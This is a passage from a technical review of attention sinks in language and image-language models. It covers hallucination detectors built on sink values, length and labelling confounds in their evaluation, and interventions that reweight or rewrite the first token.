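| Average over the input, as in the modified RAUQ | Input | None |
| Topological divergence | Prompt | Depends on how concentrated the attention is |
| AudioRatio | Audio, or nothing if the sink is in the instructions | None, or a fall |
| All-head sink values | A sink | A rise |

Only the last measure captures the shift directly. Researchers need to test it on the same answers as the alternatives to know whether this makes it a better guide to support.

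### Sink values compared with hidden states and output probabilities

*FlashAttention with Statistics* (Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters served as proxies, each reading a source, a question and an existing answer. A logistic regression on the proxy's internal numbers then predicted whether the source supported the answer. The tests came from RAGTruth QA, HaluBench and TRIVIA+, three collections of answers with sources.

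In most cases, a model other than the proxy wrote the answer. The proxy's attention can therefore show whether the answer fits the source, but not whether the model that wrote it used the source.

The sink values resemble those in SinkProbe, except that they average the attention each token receives from the answer tokens only, so the much longer prompt does not dilute the signal. For every head, Volodichev and colleagues kept between one and ten of the highest values, and they compressed the full set to 64 numbers. Four or fewer values per head worked best in 11 of the 12 combinations of proxy and dataset. The probe therefore depended less on low-ranked tokens, which may not be sinks, than SinkProbe did with 100 scores per head.

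These values take more computation than the lookback ratio. FlashAttention, the standard software for computing attention quickly, processes the attention matrix in blocks and never stores it whole. It can add up the weight on the prompt during this pass, but a sink value combines weights from many attending tokens, each with its own softmax denominator, so it requires a second pass once those denominators are known. Still, collecting the statistics for five published detectors added only 16% to the running time of the 8-billion-parameter proxy on texts of 2,000 tokens, and 1.4% on texts of 35,000.

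The table shows the results for that proxy, with F1 first and AUROC second. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and depends on the threshold for flagging an answer. The "few heads" row uses seven attention statistics averaged over up to 32 copying heads. The last row is Qwen3.5-9B, the best of nine models instructed to judge the answers directly.

| Input to the detector | RAGTruth QA | HaluBench | TRIVIA+ |
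|---|---|---|---|
| Output probabilities | 0.433 / 0.765 | 0.665 / 0.680 | 0.576 / 0.703 |
| Attention, few heads | 0.550 / 0.856 | 0.637 / 0.660 | 0.527 / 0.645 |
| Hidden states | 0.557 / 0.862 | 0.742 / 0.846 | 0.670 / 0.804 |
| Sink values, all heads | 0.592 / 0.880 | 0.768 / 0.877 | 0.656 / 0.803 |
| Sink values and hidden states | 0.594 / 0.874 | 0.791 / 0.881 | 0.671 / 0.824 |
| Prompted judge | 0.623 / 0.909 | 0.755 / 0.859 | 0.655 / 0.786 |

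On HaluBench, 409 of the 904 test answers are unsupported, so a baseline that flags every answer would get an F1 score of about 0.62. The attention statistics from a few heads did hardly better.

Sink values beat output probabilities every time, on both measures and at all four proxy sizes. They beat hidden states in 8 of the 12 combinations, including all four on RAGTruth QA but only one on TRIVIA+. The differences were mostly small. Hidden states were also at a disadvantage because they came from a single middle layer, while the sink values covered every head in every layer.

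Adding sink values to hidden states raised the AUROC in all 12 combinations, by 0.002 to 0.035. The improvement in F1 was statistically significant in only two of them, both on HaluBench. Sink values seem to contain some information that one layer of hidden states lacks, but the amount varies between datasets.

The comparison provides less evidence about whether sinks work better than other attention statistics. Only the sink values came from all heads, which may explain their lead over the statistics from a few heads. Lookback ratios or entropies from all heads might do as well. When Volodichev and colleagues searched 22 attention features for the most useful ones, they kept the first token's sink rate and dropped every version of the lookback ratio, which slightly favors sinks. But this search used one proxy and one dataset, and the features overlap in what they measure.

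### What the answer alone gives away

A detector can also score well without comparing the answer with its source. Volodichev and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the words and word pairs in each answer, weighting rarer ones more heavily. They gave it neither the source nor the question, yet its AUROC on the original HaluBench was 0.84. In the largest part of that benchmark, supported answers were mostly short names and unsupported ones were long sentences.

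After they removed answers from that part so that both kinds were equally common at every length, the word classifier's AUROC fell to 0.66. The table above uses this filtered version. The same kind of classifier scored 0.73 on RAGTruth QA and 0.66 on TRIVIA+. All-head sink values scored well above the word classifiers on all three datasets, so they must reflect more than these word counts. They may also reflect properties of the answer other than whether the source supports it, since an 8-billion-parameter model can detect that an answer is implausible without using the source. Giving the proxy the same answers without their sources would show how much of the signal remains.

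### The sink rate in copying heads

A trained probe can use any pattern that separates the labels, so a single number with a fixed meaning is a stricter test of the hypothesis. Volodichev and colleagues tested the sink rate from a detector called INTRYGUE. This is the average attention from the answer to the strongest sink in the model's copying heads. INTRYGUE uses it to adjust the uncertainty of the model's output, and a higher rate presumably means a higher risk. Labels were needed only to choose the number of heads.

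With the 8-billion-parameter proxy and that number chosen on all six parts of HaluBench together, the AUROC varied greatly between parts.

| Part of HaluBench | Sink rate in copying heads |
|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.91 |
| RAGTruth | 0.80 |
| CovidQA | 0.72 |
| DROP | 0.56 |
| PubMedQA | 0.53 |
| FinanceBench | 0.49 |

Each part had only about 150 test answers, so differences of less than 0.1 mean little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is much larger. The average was 0.67, close to RAUQ (0.66) and the full INTRYGUE (0.67), and higher than topological divergence (0.60). A simplified lookback ratio that averaged at most ten heads scored 0.48, but this is weak evidence about the original classifier, which has a separate coefficient for each head.

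This supports a limited version of the hypothesis and agrees with what Bazarova and colleagues saw in copying heads. When an answer should come straight from the passage, a high sink rate in those heads can indicate that the passage does not contain it. DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic, so a model can pick out the right numbers and still get the answer wrong, and the correct total may not be in the passage to copy. In these tests, sink values predict whether the passage supports an answer better than output probabilities do, and about as well as hidden states. No comparison yet shows that they predict it better than other attention statistics measured across the same heads.

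## Controls for answer length, labels and change of task

A classifier given only the answer can do fairly well on some benchmarks, and the simplest property it can use is length. Wrong answers are often longer than right ones, and most attention statistics change with text length even if every head behaves the same way. A detector can also look better than it is because of how researchers labeled the answers, or because they trained and tested it on the same kind of question.

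### How length enters a sink score

Suppose that in some head, every later token gives the first token the same weight p. The first token's weight on itself is always 1, so in a text of T tokens

sink score = (1 + (T − 1) p) / T = p + (1 − p) / T

For p = 0.6, the score is 0.64 in a 10-token text and 0.604 in a 100-token text, although the head behaves the same way in both.

SinkProbe averages over the prompt and the answer together, which shrinks the difference. After a 50-token prompt, answers of 10 and 50 tokens would score 0.607 and 0.604. A gap that small could separate right from wrong answers only if p hardly varied for other reasons. The grounding hypothesis also predicts higher scores for wrong answers, whereas longer wrong answers would score slightly lower. But a trained probe can use a difference in either direction. The lower-ranked scores may also depend more on length, because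 a longer answer has more tokens that could rank highly.

Volodichev and colleagues used a version that averages only the attention from answer tokens. If the sink is in the prompt, its score in this example is exactly p for an answer of any length. The arithmetic is a good reason to control for length, but it does not show that length explains any published result.

### Length as a detector

In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well length alone predicts errors. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B answer questions from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD without giving them any passages. GPT-4o mini compared the answers with reference answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer and to vary more in length.

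The table shows AUROCs for prompts that include example questions, averaged over the three datasets. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal vectors differ between sampled answers.

| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several sampled answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Variation in length between sampled answers | 0.751 | 0.610 |
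| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

For Mistral, the length of a single answer predicted errors better than perplexity and as well as Eigenscore. The best detector for each model still outperformed every measure of length, but by only 0.02 to 0.03. The gap was wider when the prompt contained no example questions. Semantic entropy then averaged 0.760 for Llama and 0.712 for Mistral, compared with 0.64 for the length of one answer in both models.

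Some detectors may work largely by tracking answer length. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Perplexity's was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral, so a length correction derived from one model could increase the length bias in another.

Janiak and colleagues did not test any detector based on attention weights. The closest one they tested was LogDet, which comes from the same paper as AttentionScore but uses hidden states. Their results therefore provide a baseline that attention-based detectors should have to beat, but do not show how many of them do.

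### Labels that penalize long answers

Length matters even more if the labels depend on it. Many studies of hallucination detectors have labeled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, then combines the fraction of the answer and the fraction of the reference that this sequence covers. Following earlier work, Janiak and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it scored below 0.3.

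One of their examples asks when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. The reference is "1813", and the model replies with a correct 12-word sentence that ends in that year. The shared sequence is one word long, so it covers 1/12 of the answer and all of the reference, and the score is

2 × (1/12) × 1 / (1/12 + 1) = 2/13 = 0.15

ROUGE-L can label a correct answer as a hallucination because the answer is longer than the reference. With a one-word reference, an n-word answer scores at most 2 / (n + 1), so every answer of six or more words counts as wrong. ROUGE-L can also label a wrong answer as correct. If the reference is "24 episodes", the answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 and counts as right.

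The choice of labels can have a large effect on measured performance. On NQ-Open, with no example questions in the prompt, 7.8% of Mistral's answers were correct according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to GPT-4o mini. The length of a single answer had an AUROC of 0.934 with the ROUGE-L labels and 0.634 with GPT-4o mini's. The AUROC of perplexity fell from 0.852 to 0.584, a 31% drop. Janiak and colleagues report this drop as 45.9% because they divide by the lower number. For Llama the change was often small, and on TriviaQA perplexity did better with GPT-4o mini's labels.

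Santilli, Golinski and colleagues (2025) explain in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that collecting more data does not fix this, because a bias shared by the detector and the label makes the AUROC systematically wrong, not just noisier. Suppose there are two right answers, of 3 and 12 words, and two wrong answers of the same lengths. A detector that counts words has an AUROC of 0.5, counting ties as half. If the labeling rule marks the 12-word right answer as wrong, the AUROC rises to 0.83, and it would stay there with a million answers in the same proportions.

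Labels from a language model match human labels more closely than labels based on word overlap do. Srey and colleagues checked labels against a human annotator's on 100 random answers from each of three datasets. Labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, matched the annotator's on 85% of answers from TriviaQA, 55% from SciQ and 95% from PopQA, while labels from a Gemini model matched on 98%, 94% and 97%. Probes trained on the Gemini labels also had the highest AUROCs.

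SinkProbe's labels did not rely on word overlap, so the ROUGE problem should not affect its results. But wrong answers tend to be longer even when a good judge labels them. The labels also depend on how the judge is told to treat refusals. Janiak and colleagues counted refusals as hallucinations, and Llama refused 924 of the 4,150 SQuAD questions when the prompt included example questions. A detector could score better there just by recognizing refusals, even though they contain no false statement.

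### Attention studies that control for length

Agnimo and colleagues included the number of tokens as a baseline in their comparison of 46 uncertainty measures. On RAGTruth, they divided Llama-2-13B's answers into five groups by length. In the shortest group, 27% of answers contained unsupported content, compared with 85% in the longest. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, the best result for that model. AttentionScore came second with 0.69.

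AttentionScore had a correlation of 0.61 with answer length across all the tests, so it could have been just a rough proxy for length. Within the five groups of answers of similar length, length itself predicted little, with an average AUROC between 0.54 and 0.57. AttentionScore's AUROC rose from 0.50 for the shortest answers to 0.77 for the longest. It therefore had some information beyond length, but only for longer answers, and Mistral-7B did not show the same trend. RAGTruth also mixes summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data, so length may partly indicate which task the model was doing.

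For sink values, the best control is the length matching that Volodichev and colleagues applied to HaluBench. Before matching, the number of words in an answer predicted its label with an AUROC of 0.970 in HaluEval, the benchmark's largest part. Matching kept only 1,108 of the 10,000 HaluEval answers and reduced the AUROC of length to exactly 0.5 on HaluEval and 0.586 on HaluBench as a whole. Sink values from all heads still reached between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on the size of the model that read the answers. This is strong evidence that sink values carry information beyond length, at least when a model reads a finished answer together with its source. On RAGTruth QA, where they did not match lengths, the number of characters alone had an AUROC of 0.72, and the largest model's sink values had 0.88.

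A different approach is to choose a measure that has no average over the answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, used only the output probabilities for the first token of the answer that has content. If H is the entropy of the 100 most likely candidates for that token, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1, then

confidence = 1 − H / log 100

This formula does not use answer length, but its result can still correlate with length if the model writes more when it is unsure. The correlation was between −0.11 and −0.25. Wrong answers tend to be both longer and less confident, so Gabriel and Wang then controlled for correctness. The correlation fell to between −0.02 and −0.04 on PopQA, but stayed near −0.18 for two of the three models on TriviaQA.

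The same calculation would be easy to add to a study of sink scores. First-token confidence is also a strong baseline. Its AUROC averages 0.82 over two datasets and three models, and it requires no attention weights or training. SinkProbe's published comparison doesn't include this kind of measure or answer length.

### From one kind of question to another

Even a probe that does not rely on length may learn something specific to its training questions. Srey and colleagues tested this with their 19 kinds of internal feature on five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Their seven datasets fall into three groups of short factual, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. They trained each linear probe on one dataset, then tested it on the same dataset, on another from the same group, and on one from a different group.

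Two of the features use attention. One is each head's lookback ratio, averaged over the answer. The other, recent-token attention, is the weight each head gives to each of the two preceding answer tokens. The first column of results averages over all five models, while the other two columns cover only Qwen3-8B, so small differences between the first column and the others mean little.

| Feature | Same dataset | Same kind of question | Different kind of question |
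|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio | 0.824 | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Recent-token attention | 0.812 | 0.774 | 0.530 |
| Average hidden state | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Internal variance | 0.756 | 0.760 | 0.746 |

The lookback ratio transferred very well between datasets of the same kind, where it was the best of the 19 features, but it was barely better than guessing on a different kind of question. Hidden states also lost most of their advantage. Internal variance started well behind and hardly changed. It consists of only three numbers. Two describe how the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the average entropy of the output probabilities. In Gemma 3 12B, attention features and hidden states also lost much of their lead, but the other features ranked in a different order.

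The number of inputs may partly explain the difference. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, so a probe on lookback ratios has to fit 1,152 coefficients from about 800 answers and can easily fit patterns specific to one dataset. But results can also be unstable with few inputs. One component of internal variance had an average AUROC of 0.53 when trained and tested on the same dataset, but 0.72 and 0.66 in the two transfer tests. Srey and colleagues attribute such improvements to probes that could not reliably learn whether a high value means a right or a wrong answer.

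Answer length may be another reason. In the version of the lookback ratio that Srey and colleagues use, the first answer token always has a ratio of 1. If the ratio is r at every later token, the average over an answer of T tokens is

r + (1 − r) / T

which has the same form as the sink score. But T now counts only the answer, so the effect is much larger. For r = 0.2, the average is 0.60 for an answer of two tokens and 0.28 for one of ten. A probe trained on factual questions could learn that low ratios mean long and probably wrong answers, a rule that would be useless on multiple-choice questions, where all the answers have the same short format. None of the 19 features is length itself, so the study cannot show how much this matters.

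Untrained measures have a related problem, because the best one depends more on the task than on the model. When Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 measures on different datasets with the same model, the rankings hardly agreed (Kendall's τ between 0.09 and 0.13). The rankings agreed more when the dataset stayed the same and the model changed (τ between 0.30 and 0.71).

Srey and colleagues did not test sink scores, so their results do not show that SinkProbe would fail on new kinds of question. They do give a reason to expect problems, because SinkProbe also fits a linear probe to thousands of attention values from all heads. Its AUROCs, like the main results for sink values on HaluBench, come from training and testing on the same dataset, as in the first column of the table. The lookback ratio did equally well in that column but failed almost completely in the last, so a high score in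 the first column is very weak evidence of transfer.

### From short answers to longer texts

Srey and colleagues also trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to longer texts. Three models wrote about 500 people, places, works and events, in up to 512 tokens each. A Gemini model split the texts into single factual claims, and GPT-5.4 mini judged whether each claim was true. It had reference material only for one set of biographies. The table gives average AUROCs over the other eight sets of texts.

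| Detector | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratio, trained on the seven datasets | 0.614 | 0.486 | 0.622 |
| Lookback ratio, trained on 256 claims from biographies | 0.638 | 0.548 | 0.639 |
| Internal variance, trained on the seven datasets | 0.681 | 0.591 | 0.660 |
| Entropy of output probabilities, untrained | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |

The lookback ratio did worse than the untrained entropy measure in all three models, and in Gemma it was no better than guessing. Training on a few hundred claims from similar texts helped somewhat. Scores also varied widely around the averages. In Llama, the probe trained on the seven datasets had an AUROC of 0.75 for claims about films and 0.51 for claims about inventions. Srey and colleagues did not carry recent-token attention forward to this test.

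These models wrote from memory, so the test concerns factual truth. It does not show how well attention features transfer between tasks that supply a source.

### What an alarm needs besides a high AUROC

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks answers, but an alarm also needs a threshold for flagging each answer as it comes. A threshold chosen on one kind of input may not suit another, as when the speech detector flagged 76% of telephone transcripts. Gabriel and Wang recommend setting a separate threshold for each intended use and reporting the error rate and the share of answers that pass. A probe's predicted probability is not a safe substitute for setting thresholds this way. In tests by Srey and colleagues, the lookback probe's predictions differed from the actual rate of correct answers by about 21 percentage points on average, even on the dataset used for training.

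How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the model is wrong. Let e be the share of answers that are wrong, c the share of wrong answers that the detector catches, and f the share of right answers that it flags by mistake. Then

share of alarms that are correct = e c / (e c + (1 − e) f)

Suppose a detector catches 80% of wrong answers and flags 20% of right ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.88, roughly the best result for sink values on HaluBench. It would classify 1,000 answers as follows.

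| Wrong answers | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 360 | 110 | 77% |
| 5% | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| 1% | 8 | 198 | 4% |

The error rate in the first row is close to that of the HaluBench test set, and several of SinkProbe's datasets had even higher error rates. In Srey and colleagues' eight test sets of longer texts, between 5% and 33% of claims were wrong, depending on the model and topic. At an error rate of 5%, raising the threshold so that the detector flags only 2% of correct answers would reduce false alarms from 190 to 19, but it would then catch only about 18 of the 50 errors. Studies that report only AUROC omit this trade-off, which largely determines whether anyone would keep using the detector.

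The alarm needs attention weights, which companies that offer a model only through an online service may not provide. Even with full access, the weights can take too much memory to store. Volodichev and colleagues calculate that keeping every attention matrix of Qwen3-8B for a text of 8,400 tokens would take 152 gigabytes, more than their graphics processor could hold. Their software avoids storing the matrices, but it works only on finished answers, so it cannot give a warning while the model is writing. It also collects no statistics from layers with sliding-window attention, which some newer models use.

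A second model can read the answer instead, but the probe's accuracy depends on which model reads it. When Qwen3-4B read the claims Qwen3-8B wrote, the lookback probe trained on the seven datasets had an AUROC of 0.66, slightly better than the 0.61 from Qwen3-8B's own attention. When Gemma 3 12B read the same claims, the AUROC was 0.44.

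## Interventions that change attention to sinks

Even a detector that worked on every kind of question would not show whether attention to a sink affects the answer. A hard question could make heads attend more to the sink and also lead the model to a wrong answer, without either causing the other. Researchers can test for a causal link by changing the sink while the model runs and checking whether the answers change.

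An intervention can act in three places. Changing the attention weight alters how much a head takes from the sink and, because the weights sum to 1, from every other token. Changing the sink's value vector alters what the sink adds, but not the weights in that layer. Changing the sink's representation, from which later layers compute its key and value, alters both the weights and what the sink adds in those layers. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tests the score and the value separately in models that generate by gradually removing noise, whereas most interventions on language models change more than one thing at once.

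### Turning the sink's weight up or down

The most direct intervention comes from Han, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroTuning*. They multiply the first token's weight by a factor γ and then rescale all the weights so that they sum to 1 again. If a is the original weight on the first token,

new weight on the first token = γ a / (1 + (γ − 1) a)

new weight on any other token = old weight / (1 + (γ − 1) a)

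Suppose a head gives 0.7 of its attention to the first token, 0.2 to the source passage and 0.1 to the answer so far. With γ = 0.5, the weights become 0.54, 0.31 and 0.15. Both the passage and the answer gain attention, and the passage still gets twice as much as the answer. If the first token's value vector is close to zero, the head's output keeps its direction and becomes about 1.5 times as long. Weakening a no-op sink therefore amplifies the head's existing output but does not by itself shift it toward the source.

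Han and colleagues first scaled attention to the first token by the same factor in all heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Increasing this attention helped the model judge the sentiment of film reviews, while reducing it helped on logic problems and on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The effect also differed between heads, so the final method scales only some of them, using 500 labeled examples to choose the heads and the factor. Accuracy rose from 73.2% to 91.6% on the film reviews, from 69.6% to 82.4% on BoolQ, and from 67.4% to 68.8% on MMLU.

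Some of these gains have little to do with grounding. On the film reviews, the unmodified model sometimes answered "neutral" when the only allowed answers were "positive" and "negative", and scaling corrected the format. Scaling fixed more than 80% of errors made with confidence below 0.5, but almost none of those made with very high confidence. On BoolQ, a small amount of ordinary fine-tuning on the same 500 examples reached 81.2%, so much of that gain may come from adapting to the task. Extreme scaling factors made the model worse. It fell into repetitive loops with almost no attention on the first token, and failed to follow complex instructions with far too much.

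As a control, Han and colleagues scaled the second, third, middle and last tokens instead, which helped less. This control is weak because scaling a token changes the other weights more when that token already has more attention. With γ = 1.5, scaling a token with a weight of 0.01 lowers every other weight by 0.5%, while scaling a first token with a weight of 0.7 lowers them by 26%. Scaling the first token could therefore have helped most just because it had the largest weight.

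### Partial and full removal

In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) weakened the sink by changing the first token's vector. In Qwen3-4B, this token develops massive activations in layer 7. From that layer on, they set some of the vector's coordinates to zero before each attention computation, starting with those that the preceding normalization multiplies by the largest learned weights. The table shows results without further training. Higher is better in every column, including XSTest, which measures needless refusals. The columns come from models that they had fine-tuned for different purposes.

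| Share of coordinates set to zero | Average of five question sets | GSM8K | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4 | 20.3 | 66.2 |
| 10% | 64.9 | 22.0 | 67.2 |
| 70% | 64.6 | 22.1 | 74.0 |
| 100% | 37.9 | 20.9 | 79.8 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that moderate weakening helps and full removal hurts. Weakening raised scores on the question sets by half a point or less, though the gains were larger on the other two tests, GSM8K and XSTest. Full removal hurt only on the question sets, and the harm also depended on training. A model fine-tuned with the whole vector set to zero from the start averaged 62.2, so most of the collapse came from removing something the trained model relied on. This agrees with the results for gated models, which do well without strong sinks because they never had to depend on them.

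In the study's control experiments, zeroing random coordinates, or those with the largest activations, made the model substantially worse, so disturbing the first token is not enough to produce the benefit. But the edit that helped changes the token's key and value together, and none of the benchmarks measures whether a source supports the answer.

### Writing the source into the first token

The causal mask normally prevents the first token from containing information about the rest of the prompt. Two methods add such information so that tokens attending to the first token can use it. *SinkTrack* writes features of the image or text into the first token. *BOS Summary* (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) lets the first token collect the information itself.

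The first version of *SinkTrack* replaced the first token's value vector with an average of the context's features, and the model produced meaningless text. In the final version, the first token attends to the context's features instead of to itself in every fifth layer, and all other tokens attend as usual. Attention to the first token is almost the same before and after the edit, and in Llama3.1-8B the token still received 0.58 of the attention after 1,024 generated tokens. Any benefit must therefore come from what the sink contains, not from a lower sink weight.

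The headline result is a gain of 21.6 percentage points on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. The baseline was a prompt asking the model to think step by step, which did much worse than asking for the answer directly. The table shows accuracy. M3CoT requires several steps of reasoning about an image, and POPE asks whether particular objects are in an image.

| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Step by step | SinkTrack |
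|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, SQuAD2.0 | 78.7 | 58.2 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQuAD2.0 | 81.0 | 77.4 | 81.0 |
| MiniCPM3-4B, SQuAD2.0 | 62.9 | 63.6 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, M3CoT | 39.2 | 44.1 | 66.9 |
| Gemma3-12B, M3CoT | 41.9 | 60.3 | 60.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 78.2 | 83.7 | 85.5 |

The gain over direct answers on SQuAD2.0 was 1.1 points for Llama and about zero for the other two models. For those two, macro-F1, which weights rare and common kinds of answer equally, fell by 2 to 4 points. The extra computation is negligible, at less than a millisecond per prompt for Llama.

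A second test did not reproduce the large gain on M3CoT. When Zhu and colleagues ran *SinkTrack* on the same model and benchmark, it scored 62.7%, and step-by-step prompting alone scored 63.0%. Their prompt prescribed an exact format for the final answer, so the low baseline in the original paper may be partly due to answers the scoring program could not read. The abstract in the conference listing of *SinkTrack* also gives a different headline result, a gain of 18.9% for Llama on QuAC, a set of conversational questions about a text, but the full paper's table shows a gain of 6.6 points over step-by-step prompting and 1.1 over direct answers.

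BOS Summary makes a smaller change. It lifts the causal mask for the first token only, in one layer, while the model reads the prompt, so that this token can attend to the whole prompt. The token then carries information specific to that prompt. Zhu and colleagues could use its vector in later layers to identify the right prompt among 500 up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B.

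Unlike *SinkTrack*, this edit also weakens the sink, because replacing the vector also changes the key. Attention to the first token fell by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 points in Qwen3-VL-8B. In the Gemma models that process images, most of the released attention went to the image, while in Qwen3-VL nearly all of it went to the question and instructions.

In all four image-language models, BOS Summary had the highest accuracy on M3CoT and on MMStar, another test of visual reasoning, beating the next-best method by 0.7 to 2.6 points. Its results are less favorable on tests that depend more directly on the source. The next table gives Zhu and colleagues' scores for all three methods, each combined with step-by-step prompting. RACE is a reading-comprehension exam. Scores are accuracies, except on QuAC, where they measure word overlap with reference answers.

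| Model and benchmark | Direct answer | Step by step | First-token weight scaled | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE | 83.5 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 86.5 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, POPE | 89.2 | 88.1 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 89.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B, POPE | 83.9 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RACE | 83.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 84.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, QuAC | 51.6 | 42.7 | 43.6 | 44.2 | 48.7 |
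| Gemma-3-12B, QuAC | 58.8 | 57.6 | 54.7 | 54.7 | 58.7 |

No method consistently beats asking for the answer directly. On QuAC, BOS Summary mainly recovers the performance lost to step-by-step prompting. It also had a tuning advantage over *SinkTrack*, because Zhu and colleagues chose BOS Summary's layer separately for each model and benchmark but left *SinkTrack* at its published settings. This advantage was probably small, since accuracy was nearly the same for most choices of layer.

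The size of the drop in sink attention does not explain the gains. The drop was smallest on Llama, where the method beat the next-best one by 3.6 points on average, and largest on Qwen3-VL, where it led by 1.4. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not separate the effects of the added content and the weaker sink. If the two methods work for the same reason, the added content is the more likely one, since *SinkTrack* does not change the sink's weight.

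Neither paper includes a control based on the replacement test from vision transformers, which would settle this. The control would give the first token a summary of the wrong prompt. If accuracy still improved, the summary's content could not be the reason.

### Sinks in image-language models

Most attempts to reduce hallucination by changing sinks involve models that take images as input. These models convert an image into tokens and usually place them between a system message and the user's question. Researchers disagree on what to do with the sinks. The remedies for hallucination that Su and colleagues list include both moving attention away from sinks and preserving or strengthening them. *KVSmooth* (2026) notes that methods for weakening sinks do not explain why sinks would trigger hallucinations.

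Some of the evidence is only correlational. *SAGE* (2026) reports that hallucinations cluster within five tokens after the model generates a sink token, and uses sink tokens as a signal to check the text against the image. But if a sink token such as a full stop appeared every ten tokens, half of all tokens would fall within five tokens after one.

In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) identified sinks among the image tokens. These visual sinks lie mostly in the background, attract attention regardless of what the model is writing, and contribute almost nothing to the output. The paper proposes moving attention from them to more informative parts of the image, in heads that specialize in images. If the visual sinks contribute almost nothing, any benefit probably comes from the added attention to the rest of the image rather than the reduced attention to the sinks, and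 the added attention could be taken from elsewhere.

Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026) separated these two steps in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, using LLaVA-1.5 7B, which tends to answer "yes" to yes-or-no questions about images. In such models, the tokens before the image, including the start marker, often receive over 70% of the attention. Chan and colleagues either removed this attention or moved it to the image and the question, in the last eight of the model's 32 layers. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, then the percentage of "yes" answers.

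| Benchmark ("yes" is correct) | Unchanged | Removed | Redistributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| HallusionBench (42%) | 45.6 / 89.8 | 45.7 / 89.3 | 53.3 / 59.6 |
| NaturalBench (50%) | 60.2 / 85.7 | 61.0 / 84.6 | 66.0 / 66.7 |
| Winoground (50%) | 53.4 / 95.4 | 53.6 / 94.8 | 57.9 / 75.4 |
| MME (50%) | 79.0 / 42.3 | 78.9 / 41.2 | 72.8 / 29.0 |

Removing the attention to the sink had almost no effect, as expected if the sink is a no-op. Redistributing that attention had a large effect because it multiplies the remaining weights. If the system tokens had 0.7 of a head's attention, every other weight becomes 3.3 times as large. The benefit therefore comes from amplifying other tokens, not from reducing attention to the sink. On HallusionBench, giving all the released attention to the question raised accuracy to 58.0%, while giving it all to the image raised it to only 51.5%, so more attention to the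 image was not the main reason for the improvement.

The modified model may also be more inclined to say "no". Chan and colleagues argue that it doesn't simply answer "no" to everything, using pairs of nearly identical prompts with opposite answers. The share of pairs with both answers right rose from 7.4% to 19.5% on Winoground. But a uniform shift toward "no" could also produce this rise. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever an internal score is above 0, and a pair whose correct answers are "yes" and "no" has scores of 3 and 1. The model says "yes" to both and gets the second wrong. Lowering both scores by 2 makes both answers right, although the model distinguishes the images no better than before.

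A uniform shift would also explain why accuracy fell on MME, where the model already said "yes" too rarely. The same pattern appears on POPE, where accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.1% on the part for which the model said "yes" too often, and fell from 90.4% to 88.7% on the part for which its answers were already balanced. Chan and colleagues instead suggest that redistribution helps with fine detail and hurts when a general impression of the image is enough. Comparing the AUROC of the model's probability of "yes" before and after the change would help decide between these explanations, because a uniform shift leaves the ranking unchanged.

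*Vocabulary Hijacking in LVLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raises a similar doubt about image descriptions. It examines "inert tokens", which are image tokens that receive a lot of attention and whose internal vectors, when translated into words, give the same meaningless word in layer after layer ("kwiet" in one model). Heads that process images gave inert tokens a larger share of their attention when the model named an object that was not in the image.

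Chen and colleagues then selected the heads that attended most to the other image tokens and strengthened their attention to the image. In LLaVA-1.5 7B, the share of descriptions mentioning a nonexistent object fell from 48.2% to 18.2%, and scores on MME rose slightly. However, these results do not show that attention left the sinks. The method increases each image token's weight by a multiple of the average weight that the layer's heads give that token. Inert tokens have high averages, so they may receive some of the largest increases.

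The descriptions also seem to have become more cautious, which probably explains some of the improvement. Nonexistent objects fell from 14.2% to 3.8% of all objects mentioned, but the F1 score, which also penalizes leaving out real objects, rose only from 76.4 to 76.7. If both figures use the same object counts, the share of real objects mentioned fell from about 69% to 64%. The same calculation for another model, Shikra-7B, gives a fall from about 68% to 58%.

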